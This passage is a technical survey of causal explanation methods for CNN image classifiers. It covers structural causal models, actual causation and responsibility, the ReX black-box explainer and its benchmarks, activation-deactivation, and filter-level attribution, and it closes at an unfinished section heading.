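# Causal explanations of image classifications by convolutional neural networks, and whether outsiders can check them

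## What makes an explanation of a CNN's prediction causal?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a type of neural network that engineers use mainly for images. Given a photograph or a scan, a trained CNN classifier returns a label such as "cat" or "pneumonia", usually with a score, but without a reason. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to supply the reasons. Those who work on causal explanation look for them by experiment. They change something in the image or the network, hold the rest fixed, and record whether the label changes. The reasons matter in practice because a classifier can reach the right label for a bad reason, and then fail when that reason no longer leads to the right label.

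### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale scan and three per pixel for a colour photograph. The first layer of a CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a sum of 0 over a uniform patch. Over a patch that is dark (0) in the left and middle columns and bright (1) in the right, it gives 3. The sums from all positions form a feature map, which for this filter has high values wherever the image goes from dark to bright, left to right. Training adjusts the filters' weights, which nobody sets by hand, until the network's labels match those in the training set as closely as possible.

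One layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. A simple non-linear function then transforms every value (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and pooling layers often shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The next layer's filters run over these maps instead of the pixels. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes the hierarchy that typically results, in which filters near the input respond to edges and blobs, and later ones respond to textures and parts of objects. The last layers reduce the final maps to one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that sum to 1, by dividing each e^(z_i) by the sum of e^(z_j) over all C classes. For example, scores of 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy" become 0.88 and 0.12.

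A saliency map works backward from a class score to the image, giving each pixel a number for its importance to that score. Users normally view it as a heat map laid over the image. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) even defines the problem of explanation as assigning a relevance score to every pixel. An early method, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), ranks pixels by the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. This answers a "what if" question, but only about slight changes. A score can barely change when pixels change slightly and still drop sharply when a whole region is removed, so a gradient map alone does not show whether the classifier needed that region.

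### Association and intervention

A hypothetical hospital has two X-ray machines. It uses the mobile one for patients too ill to leave the ward, and that machine prints a small "M" in the corner of every image. The training set has 1,000 images. Of the 500 with the mark, 400 show pneumonia; of the 500 without it, 100 do. One classifier responds only to the lungs and classifies every image correctly, while another responds only to the corner.

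The lung classifier returns "pneumonia" for 80% of the marked images and 20% of the unmarked ones, even though it does not use the mark. This gap of 60 percentage points is an association, which arises because severe illness makes both pneumonia and the use of the mobile machine more likely. An auditor can test whether a classifier uses the mark through an intervention, such as erasing the mark from all 1,000 images or printing it on all of them. The lung classifier returns "pneumonia" for the same 500 images either way. The corner classifier returns it for no images when the mark is erased and for all 1,000 when it is printed.

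The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this contrast. P(Y = pneumonia | M = 1) is the share of "pneumonia" outputs among images that happen to carry the mark, and P(Y = pneumonia | do(M = 1)) is the share when someone puts the mark on the images. For the lung classifier, these shares are 0.8 and 0.5. Carloni notes that real medical classifiers learn such shortcuts and become unreliable on chest X-rays from a different hospital or machine.

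### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

Before intervening, one has to be clear about what the intervention changes and what it leaves alone. A structural causal model (SCM) records this. It consists of variables and of equations that fix how each variable depends on others. Factors outside the model set the exogenous variables, and the equations then determine the remaining, endogenous ones. For the hospital, let U stand for the patient's background condition, including how ill the patient is:

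- M = f_M(U): the mark, present when the patient was too ill to move
- D = f_D(U): the disease
- R = f_R(D, U): the pixels of the lung region
- Y = f(R, M): the output, where f is the classifier

The intervention do(M = 0) replaces the equation for M with M = 0 and solves the system again. This can change Y but not D or R, because M does not appear in their equations. The equals sign here denotes a one-way assignment, so erasing the mark can change the output, but overwriting the output does not change the mark. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, warns against rearranging these equations as in school algebra, since X = U + Y does not imply that Y = X − U.

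A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a single case, such as which label a scan with a mark in its corner, labelled "pneumonia", would have received without the mark. Pearl's procedure is to infer the background values from what was observed, make the change, and solve the equations with those values held fixed. For the mark, the inference is trivial because the scan already contains everything the network received. The inference becomes hard when the change would cause other changes. For example, working out how a classifier would have labelled the same face thirty years older requires a model of how age affects hair and skin.

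The XAI literature uses "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. In that literature, a "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, as Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) point out in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*.

### Actual causes and back-ups

An explanation of a CNN's prediction on one image is a claim of actual causation, meaning that a particular fact caused a particular outcome. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of this kind, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim. Lawyers have a standard test for actual causation, the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced B anyway. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle,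 and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although almost everyone would call it the cause.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed the most influential repair. In the version that Halpern and Pass (2025) set out in *Causality Without Causal Models*, a fact X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

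1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if one freezes them at the values they actually had and changes X, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. X = x contains no superfluous part. This excludes "Suzy threw and sneezed".

Freezing variables at their actual values is what distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Let SH and BH record whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the intact bottle, with SH = 1 exactly when Suzy throws, BH = 1 exactly when Billy throws and SH = 0, and the bottle shattering when either is 1. BH is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument does not work for Billy, because it would require holding SH at 0, and SH was actually 1.

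In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern adapt the example to two coupled pixels. Switching one on turns the other off, even if the other has power, and the image counts as "active" if either is lit. They add that existing explainers ignore such dependencies because they treat pixels as independent. This assumption simplifies the computation considerably, but Chockler and Halpern grant that it is generally false of real pictures, where, for example, a cat's ear makes a cat's eye below it more likely.

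A simpler kind of redundancy is probably more relevant to CNNs. Suppose that either the mark or a shadow on the lung would be enough for the prediction "pneumonia", and that a scan has both. Covering only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so an auditor who tests them one at a time finds no cause. Halpern's 2015 paper gives an example with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, which also allows one to set other variables to values they did not have, each source is a cause. Under the modified definition above, the two together form one cause and each is only part of it. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

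Responsibility replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, the outcome already depends on every winning vote, so k is 0 and each voter for the winner has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters must switch before the outcome depends on any one vote, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. The mark and the shadow each have responsibility 1/2, because one must be removed before the outcome depends on the other.

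Chockler and Halpern also give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, but Suzy's score depends on a modelling choice. Freezing BH at its actual value changes nothing, so the formula, applied literally, would give k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. Her score is 1/2 only if the modeller rules out the scenario in which Billy throws alone and misses, on the ground that his aim is perfect. A responsibility score for a pixel or a filter likewise depends on which variables and settings the modeller allows.

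### Causes of the output and causes in the world

In the hospital model, only the last equation is the classifier. The others describe patients, machines and lungs. The mark may have caused the output "pneumonia", but it certainly did not cause the disease, so explaining the output is different from explaining the disease. Most of the methods that researchers have built for CNNs address only the output. A map that highlights a patch of lung is evidence about f, and it is evidence about the disease only if we also assume that f tracks the disease for the right reasons.

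Whether the gap matters depends on how the program is used. Carloni and colleagues illustrate this with two examples from the philosophers of science Zednik and Boelsen. In the first, a bank's program rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with twice the income. The program decides who gets the loan, so the explanation accurately describes what would happen at that income. In the second, a program estimates a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes, and the explanation is that the estimate would be lower if the patient weighed less. Losing weight might not change the patient's actual risk, because the program only approximates the biology.

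The same review shows that the two research fields came together only recently. Carloni and colleagues searched four databases and kept 51 peer-reviewed publications, which they sorted by the relation each drew between causality and XAI. Some criticise XAI for relying on correlations. Only three explicitly treat XAI as a source of hypotheses for causal science, to be confirmed by later experiments. The others use causal tools to build explanations. The reviewers favour this approach, with the caveat that its conclusions depend on strong and often untestable assumptions about how the data arose. Their search excluded preprints, which is an important omission because much of the field's work appears as preprints.

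Karimi (2026) defends a stronger thesis in *Position*, that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Researchers often blame the field's conflicting metrics and failed sanity checks on the lack of any correct explanation to compare against. Karimi argues that a correct answer exists, namely the true structural causal model (SCM) of the system in question. He offers two theorems, that access to the true SCM is enough to answer six core questions about data, model and decisions, and that any other SCM gets at least one of the six wrong.

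The second theorem is less striking than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from the assumption that any two different SCMs differ in their answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi presents both results as an ideal to approximate and concedes that they replace one hard problem with another. Karimi also accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough when the aim is only to spot patterns or anomalies.

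Causal explanation is easier for a CNN than for diabetes, because the causal model of the classifier is the network's own computation, which its owner has in full. An experimenter can also run the same image through the network as often as needed with one thing altered. Karimi therefore counts tracing a network's internal mechanisms as exact causal discovery. But nobody can follow billions of low-level steps, so an explanation needs fewer and coarser variables, and the methods differ in how they choose them.

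### What to change, and who is in a position to change it

One can intervene on a CNN's prediction in four ways. The most direct is to cover the corner of the scan with black or grey pixels and run the classifier again. The second is to set a filter's feature map to zero inside the network. The third is to alter a nameable visible feature, such as the mark, a beard or the colour of a bird's wing, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The fourth is to let a program edit any part of the image until the label changes, then inspect what it altered.

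These options require different levels of access. Black-box access lets a user submit images and receive labels or scores. Grey-box access adds gradients, and white-box access adds all the layers and weights. Covering pixels or submitting an edited photograph requires only black-box access, while switching off a filter requires white-box access. A search for an edit that flips the label can use trial and error on outputs alone, but gradients indicate how to change the image and can greatly reduce the number of trials. An outsider with black-box access can therefore establish that the mark changes the output, but not which filters carry the effect.

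A sceptical outsider may want to audit the explainer as well as the classifier, and access to the classifier is not enough for that. Auditing the classifier means asking, for instance, whether the hospital's pneumonia program depends on the mark. Auditing the explainer means asking whether the method that produced the answer works as its publication claims. This requires the artefacts behind the publication (code, trained weights, data, data splits and settings), and their absence can hamper a check slightly or rule it out. Either audit may be possible without the other. A hospital could let an inspector submit as many scans as she likes, while nobody can reproduce the published results of the explainer she relies on. Or the explainer may have open code and a good record on public photographs, but nobody can use it to examine the hospital's program without permission to run it there. If the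 explainer highlights the corner of a scan, the inspector cannot yet tell whether the classifier uses the mark or the explainer is wrong about it. She would do well to erase the mark and run the classifier again.

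## Which pixels are enough to produce the prediction?

An inspector who suspects a mark in the corner of a scan can erase it and check whether the prediction changes. If she has no particular suspicion, she needs a program that searches the image, such as ReX. With only black-box access to the classifier, ReX looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when all the others are masked. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a set that covers less than 1% of one photograph of a ladybug.

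ReX grew out of two earlier tools. The first, according to ReX's *Background information*, was DeepCover, from 2020. It masks pixels at random and ranks them by statistical fault localisation, a technique programmers use to find the lines of code behind a bug. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) describes the second, CET, which replaced that ranking with one based on causal responsibility. CET already had most of ReX's search procedure.

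### A causal model with two levels

ReX treats the classifier as a structural causal model with an input level and an output level. The input level has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if it has the masking value. The output level has a single variable, O, which is 1 if the partly masked image gets the same label as the original and 0 otherwise. The causal model has no variables for the network's internal layers, since a black-box user cannot see them.

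Let M be this model and u₀ the context in which every pixel has the masking value. A set of pixels V_exp is a sufficient explanation if it meets two conditions:

- **EXIM1:** (M, u₀) ⊨ [V_exp = 1](O = 1). In words, restoring the pixels of V_exp to the blank image brings back the original label.
- **EXIM2:** No strict subset of V_exp satisfies EXIM1.

The second condition makes the set minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it is enough to produce the prediction. A smaller explanation may still exist elsewhere in the image.

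Suppose an image has four parts, A, B, C and D, and the classifier keeps its original label exactly when A and at least one of B and C are visible. The sufficient explanations are then {A, B} and {A, C}, and D belongs to neither. Showing A, B and C together also produces that label, but this set fails EXIM2.

Chockler and colleagues relate sufficient explanations to actual causation by starting from a blank image, which the classifier does not give the label. They prove that V_exp is a sufficient explanation exactly when the masking of V_exp is an actual cause of the missing label. This also covers back-ups, as in the scan where the mark and the shadow are each enough for "pneumonia". Restoring either one to a blank background brings the label back, so each is a sufficient explanation.

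The proof assumes that the blank image has a different label from the original. If it has the same label, the empty set meets both conditions and is the only explanation. This is a minor problem for a classifier with 1,000 classes but a serious one for a classifier with two. A program that can only return "pneumonia" or "healthy" must give a blank scan one of those labels, and every scan with that label then has an empty explanation.

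### Why ReX has to approximate

Checking EXIM1 takes one call to the classifier. Checking EXIM2 requires ruling out every strict subset of the candidate. Testing the removal of pixels one at a time is not enough, because removing one pixel can change the label and removing three can restore it. A candidate of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ strict subsets, and a typical 224 × 224 input image has 50,176 pixels.

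Chockler and colleagues prove that the difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. Deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can never be true. Their proof turns any formula φ into an artificial classifier that returns the original label if either the visible pixels make φ true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. If no set of visible pixels makes φ true, only the whole image gets the label, so the whole image is an explanation. If some set does, then either a smaller set also gets the label or the whole image does not, so the whole image is not an explanation. A fast test for explanations would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can never be true. Computing exact responsibility scores is also intractable.

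### Split, test, refine and average

ReX approximates both the scores and the explanation. With the settings that Chockler and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. It splits the image at random into four rectangular parts.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible parts. There are 15 combinations with at least one part visible, and one of them is the original image, so 14 calls are enough.
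3. It gives each part a responsibility score, based on which combinations keep the label.
4. It takes the smallest combination that keeps the label and splits its parts again. If the label needs two parts together, ReX leaves one intact while it splits the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same score.
6. It divides each part's score evenly among its pixels, starts again from a new random split, and averages the results over 20 starts.
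7. It ranks the pixels by their average score and restores them to a blank image, highest first, until the original label returns.

The refinement in step 4 relies on the assumption that the most important pixels lie in the most important parts. A decisive pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones would violate this assumption. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, especially in images designed to fool a classifier, but say they have not seen it in practice.

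ReX uses repeated starts because a single split can be uninformative. If the object sits in the middle of the image and the split cuts it into quarters, all four parts may get the same score, which doesn't show which part matters most. The paper illustrates the effect of averaging with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one start, the map of scores is crude. After 10, it has a peak on each side of the person, and after 100, the scores are highest around the rear tyre.

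The final set is always sufficient, because step 7 ends only when the classifier returns the label. It may not be minimal, because ReX never removes a pixel that later ones have made unnecessary. Chockler and colleagues describe their explanations as very close to minimal on real images. This is hard to verify, because nobody can compute the exact minimal sets for comparison. The evidence is mainly that the sets are small.

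The number of calls to the classifier is at most of order 2ˢnN, where s is the number of parts per split, n the number of pixels and N the number of starts. Each split needs up to 2ˢ calls, and the number of splits per start grows at most in proportion to n. For s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, the product is about 16 million. ReX uses far fewer calls in practice, because it stops before it reaches single pixels and follows only one combination at a time. The number of calls therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas testing every subset of pixels would take 2ⁿ calls.

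### Two rules for responsibility

The paper is inconsistent about step 3. Its Definition 4.2 sets a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" to 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it. By this definition, parts A, B and C above each score 1/2, and D scores 0.

Algorithm 1 is supposed to compute these scores, but the text around it defines them by the number of masked parts instead. A part's score depends on copies of the image in which the part is visible and the label survives, but masking the part as well would remove the label. If k is the smallest number of masked parts in any such copy, the score is 1/(k + 1). Masking A removes the label from the original image, so k is 0 and A scores 1. Masking B removes the label only if C is already masked, so k is 1 and B scores 1/2, as does C. Masking D never affects the label.

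| Part | Smallest explanation containing it | Score by Definition 4.2 | Parts to mask first (k) | Score by the text of Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A, B} or {A, C} | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | {A, B} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | {A, C} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | none | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The two rules differ, and the pseudocode matches neither. It omits the condition that masking the part must remove the label. Followed literally, it gives all four parts a score of 1, because the unmasked image already qualifies for each.

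The mismatch probably goes back to CET. Chockler and colleagues' 2021 paper describes almost the same algorithm in the same wording, but it also defines responsibility as 1/(k + 1), so the description and the definition agree. That is still the standard measure, as in Bertossi's *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026). The 2026 paper on ReX appears to have adopted a new definition and kept the old description of the algorithm. One of its examples follows the new definition, giving each part 0.5 when the label needs two parts together. Counting masked parts would give each of them 1.

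The choice of rule can affect the result. In the four-part example, counting masked parts ranks A first, so step 7 restores A, then B or C, and stops. Definition 4.2 leaves A, B and C tied, so step 7 might restore B and C before A and return three parts when two are enough. Averaging over 20 random splits may well reduce this difference on real photographs. ReX is open source, so anyone can check the code to see which rule it applies.

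### How ReX compares with other explainers

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on two CNNs, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, and on a vision transformer (ViT), which relates pieces of the image to one another instead of sliding filters over it. They used four sets of images. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs. VOC2012 and ECSSD include hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The fourth set, "Photobombing", comes from the work on CET and consists of ImageNet photographs partly covered by an artificial patch that doesn't change the label, so a good explanation should avoid the patch.

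ReX had eight rivals on ResNet50 and seven on the other networks, where the software for one method would not run. Three of them matter most here:

- LIME divides the image into segments, masks them in various combinations, and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers.
- RISE covers the image with random masks and scores a pixel by how well the classifier does when that pixel is visible.
- Grad-CAM is a white-box method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions.

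Since these methods rank pixels and don't produce minimal sets, Chockler and colleagues applied step 7 to all the rankings and compared the areas of the resulting explanations. They also computed an insertion score by restoring pixels to a blank image in ranked order, plotting the classifier's confidence in the original label, and dividing the area under the curve by the confidence on the full image. The score can exceed 1 because the confidence is sometimes higher before the least helpful pixels are restored.

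The table gives the mean results for ImageNet, with the area as a percentage of the image:

| Explainer | ResNet50: area | ResNet50: insertion | ViT: area | ViT: insertion | ConvNeXt: area | ConvNeXt: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.82 |
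| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 6.2% | 0.81 |

ReX's explanations had the smallest mean area in all 12 pairings of network and image set. The paper's summary figure, an average of 3–5% of the image, is correct only for the two CNNs. On the transformer, ReX's averages ranged from 14% to 22%.

ReX had the best insertion score in only seven of the 12 pairings. LIME led on all four image sets with the transformer, and both LIME and Grad-CAM beat ReX on the Photobombing images with ConvNeXt. ReX also did not lead on the deletion score, which is better when the model's confidence falls quickly as pixels are removed, but Chockler and colleagues dispute that this score measures the quality of an explanation.

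The comparison with human outlines depends a lot on the images. With ResNet50 on VOC2012, an average of 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the outline, against at most 32% for any other method. On ECSSD, ReX's share was 62%, below Grad-CAM's (67%) and LIME's (65%), and at least one other method also had a higher share than ReX on each of the other two networks. The paper does not explain this reversal. It reports that LIME was slightly ahead on ECSSD with the transformer, by 0.73 to 0.72, but its tables list those figures as insertion scores. The shares inside the outline were 55% and 53%.

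On the Photobombing images, 96–97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85–92% for the other methods. ReX scored highest, but methods can score well on this test even when their explanations are large. KernelShap scored 92%, although its explanations covered two thirds of the image on ResNet50. The paper describes the patches as black in one place and randomly coloured in another. If both the patches and the masking value are black, masking a patch changes nothing, which would make the test easier for any method that relies on masking.

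CET had shown a similar pattern in 2021. More than 60% of its explanations avoided the patch entirely, almost 20% more than for RISE, the runner-up. But on images where a red panda was the known correct answer, the older DeepCover did better, finding the panda in 76.7% of cases compared with 72.3% for CET.

ReX took about 4 seconds to rank an image's pixels and about 6 seconds in total. LIME also took about 4 seconds to rank them, and RISE about 10. Grad-CAM ranked them almost instantly, but extracting a minimal set brought its total to about 4 seconds. ReX is therefore fast enough for an outsider with black-box access to use. I put less weight on its lead in explanation size, because ReX is built to find small sets and the other methods, all run on default settings, are not.

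### Necessary and complete explanations

A sufficient explanation does not show what happens when its pixels are masked and the rest of the image stays visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) therefore defines two more kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that, when masked, changes the label while all other pixels remain visible. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

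In the scan with the mark and the shadow, neither is necessary on its own, because the other remains if only one is removed. Together they are necessary and form the complete explanation. In the four-part example, the necessary explanations are {A} and {B, C}, and the complete explanations are {A, B} and {A, C}.

Masking a complete explanation also shows which label the classifier gives to the rest of the image. For the ladybug, ResNet50 switched to "leaf beetle". Masking an area around the muzzle in a photograph of a colobus monkey changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler infer that the network relies on the muzzle to tell the two apart.

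Sufficiency can be a weak property, because it requires only that the original label still score highest. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation kept that label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can be the highest score among 1,000 classes. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum share, δ, of the original confidence. They also search for "adjustment pixels", which bring a complete explanation to exactly the original confidence. For the washbasin, the complete explanation had a confidence of 0.76, and the pixels added to lower it to 0.6 brought the total to 82% of the image.

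This was an extreme case of a general pattern, in which a few pixels may be enough for the label but the classifier's confidence usually depends on much more of the image. Across three networks and three image sets, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and about 14% with LIME's. Matching the original confidence took 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's.

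Even the label can change when more of the original picture is added to a set of pixels that is enough on a blank background. Image classifiers are therefore not monotonic, the term for classifiers in which a sufficient set stays sufficient as pixels are added. When Kelly and Chockler added a few pixels from the original photograph to the ladybug's sufficient explanation (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), ResNet50's label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

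A stronger definition requires a set of pixels to keep the label no matter which of the other pixels are masked. Kelly and Chockler's program tries to find such a set. It restores pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility and masks the same pixels in the original. It stops when the network gives the first image the label with enough confidence and no longer gives it to the second. The program can only approximate the definition because it tests two images per step, out of an enormous number of possible maskings.

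An image can also have several separate sufficient explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to look for them. In a photograph of a starfish, the map of responsibility had four distinct peaks, and each yielded a separate explanation. For the bus, the rear tyre alone was enough, while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. An auditor who sees only one explanation could easily conclude that the classifier needs those pixels, when it would have returned the same label without them.

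### Are pixels independent of one another?

ReX assumes that pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and colleagues call this assumption accurate for images, while Chockler and Halpern concede that it is generally false of real pictures. Specifying the intervention resolves most of this apparent conflict. For masking, the assumption holds by construction, because overwriting a cat's ear with grey in an image file does not alter the pixels of its eye. Ears and eyes appear together in photographs because cats have both, but this correlation does not make one pixel a cause of another. The assumption would fail for a question about the scene, such as how the classifier would have responded if the cat had turned its head.

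Chockler and colleagues mention one exception, concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then use those concepts to predict the label. Treating the inputs as independent may give inaccurate results for these and other models that claim to learn causes.

Independence also makes the causal theory much simpler. In ReX's model, changing one pixel never affects another, so there is no need to freeze other variables, as there was with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Freezing is the most distinctive part of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Without it, the definition still specifies precisely what ReX looks for, but it reduces to the but-for test applied to a blank image.

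### Does the classifier respond to the mask?

The other assumption is harder to defend. A photograph that is mostly blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier's response may depend as much on the black area as on the visible pixels. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, concede that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution in this sense. They answer that ReX's explanations almost always lie inside or overlap the outline a person would draw around the object.

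Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an exception in *Activation-Deactivation*. They searched a photograph of an ibex for sufficient pixels, using four different masking values. Each search found a set that the network EfficientNet-V2 labelled "ibex", but none of the four sets contained any part of the animal. Masking alone cannot show whether the network recognises an ibex by its surroundings or whether the combination of a few background pixels and a uniform mask happens to trigger the label.

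Activation-deactivation needs no masking value because it leaves the image intact and switches off the parts of the network that correspond to the excluded pixels. The version for CNNs, ConvAD, passes the full image through the first layer, along with a mask showing which pixels should count. It sets a value in the resulting feature maps to zero if the fraction of the filter's window that should count is at most a threshold τ. It then updates the mask and repeats the procedure at later layers. When all pixels count, the modified network provably gives the same output as the original.

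ConvAD doesn't fully separate visible pixels from hidden ones where they meet. Suppose that a 3 × 3 window contains three pixels that should count and six that should not, a fraction of 1/3. With the threshold τ set to 0, as in all the experiments, ConvAD keeps the value, which still carries information from the six hidden pixels. Chanchal and colleagues call this problem leakage. A threshold of 0.5 would remove that information, but also the contribution of the three visible pixels. Another possible concern is that the later layers receive feature maps with large areas of zeros, which ordinary photographs may rarely produce.

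Chanchal and colleagues compared ConvAD with four masking values on three CNNs, using 150 images from each of three collections. To measure robustness, they pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other things, and counted how often the label stayed the same. They report that ConvAD's explanations were 30–40% more robust on average than those of other methods, and transferred up to 22% better to other networks. No masking value was consistently the best. Robustness was lower on the photographs, where even explanations that had to keep 90% of the original confidence retained their label only about 20% of the time.

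The size of ConvAD's explanations accounts for some of its advantage, though it is unclear how much. With ReX's search on ImageNet and no minimum confidence, ConvAD's explanations for ResNet-50 averaged 7.1% of the image, against 2.9% with a masking value of zero. For RegNetY, the figures were 7.7% and 1.8%. A larger patch covers more of the new background and so has a better chance of keeping its label. Chanchal and colleagues likewise argue that explanations from a variant of LayerMask, a rival method, transferred well because they included most of the image. Size cannot explain all of ConvAD's advantage, however, because masking ResNet-50's images with the maximum pixel value gave explanations almost as large, at 7.0%.

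An outsider who can only submit images cannot use ConvAD, which requires white-box access. She can repeat the search with several masking values and see whether the explanations agree, but agreement would offer only limited reassurance. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), explanations from different masking values scored between 0.56 and 0.78 against one another, but at most 0.47 against ConvAD's.

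## Which parts inside the network bring the prediction about?

ReX's causal model links pixels directly to a label. An experimenter with white-box access can add the network's filters as variables between them. Each filter's variable is its feature map, and its equation computes this map from the previous layer. The intervention do(F = 0) replaces that equation with a map of zeros, and the later layers then compute the label without that filter's output. In the hospital's classifier, this could show which filters carry the effect of the mark in the corner.

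### Early causal models of a network

Engineers traditionally measure a component's importance by removing it, retraining the network and checking how much accuracy falls. To avoid the retraining, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, built a simplified causal model of the CNN with a single number for each filter. In the version that worked, this number is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the filter's feature map. A regression predicts it from the corresponding numbers for all the filters in the previous layer. The researchers also zeroed a random 10% of a layer's filters, recorded the effect on later layers and used these results in fitting the regressions. To rank the filters, they set each filter's number to zero in the causal model and noted the drop in the model's accuracy.

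The ranking can only be as good as the simplified model. Narendra and colleagues checked three models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of its causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| LeNet5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |

They call these results satisfactory, but only the first is reassuring. If both figures for LeNet5 come from the same images, the causal model must disagree with the network on at least 12% of them, so it's a better classifier than LeNet5 but a poor description of it. For ResNet32, the disagreement is at least 20%, possibly because ResNets have connections that skip layers, whereas the causal model links each filter only to the layer before. An even simpler version, with one bit per filter, did worse than guessing, although its best regressions were 98.7% accurate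 on average.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, needed no simplified copy, because they treated the trained network's own equations as the structural causal model. They defined the average causal effect of setting a neuron xᵢ to the value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

Here y is the output, and E is the average over the values of the other inputs. The baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] over all values a that the neuron can take. The effect is the difference in average output between fixing the neuron at α and fixing it at a random value.

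Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function y = ab as an example. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, credits a with 3.5 when the input is (3, 5) and with 51 when it is (3, 100), although a is 3 both times. The average causal effect of a is the same for both inputs. If a ranges evenly from 0 to 10 and b averages 50, then E[y | do(a = 3)] is 150, the baseline averaged over a is 250, and the effect is −100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this consistency as an advantage. It is useful for describing the network in general, but for a single input it hides the fact that a change in a matters more when b is 100.

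Computing the average directly would mean running the training set through the network again for every neuron and value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor approximation instead:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) Σ)

The first term is the output for the average input μ, with xᵢ fixed at α. The second term corrects for how the inputs vary together (their covariance Σ) and how sharply the function curves (its second derivatives ∇²f). In this method the neurons are inputs, such as pixels. The derivation eliminates the hidden layers by substituting their equations into one another. The same difference of averages makes sense for a hidden filter, but it would still describe many images rather than one.

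### CexCNN

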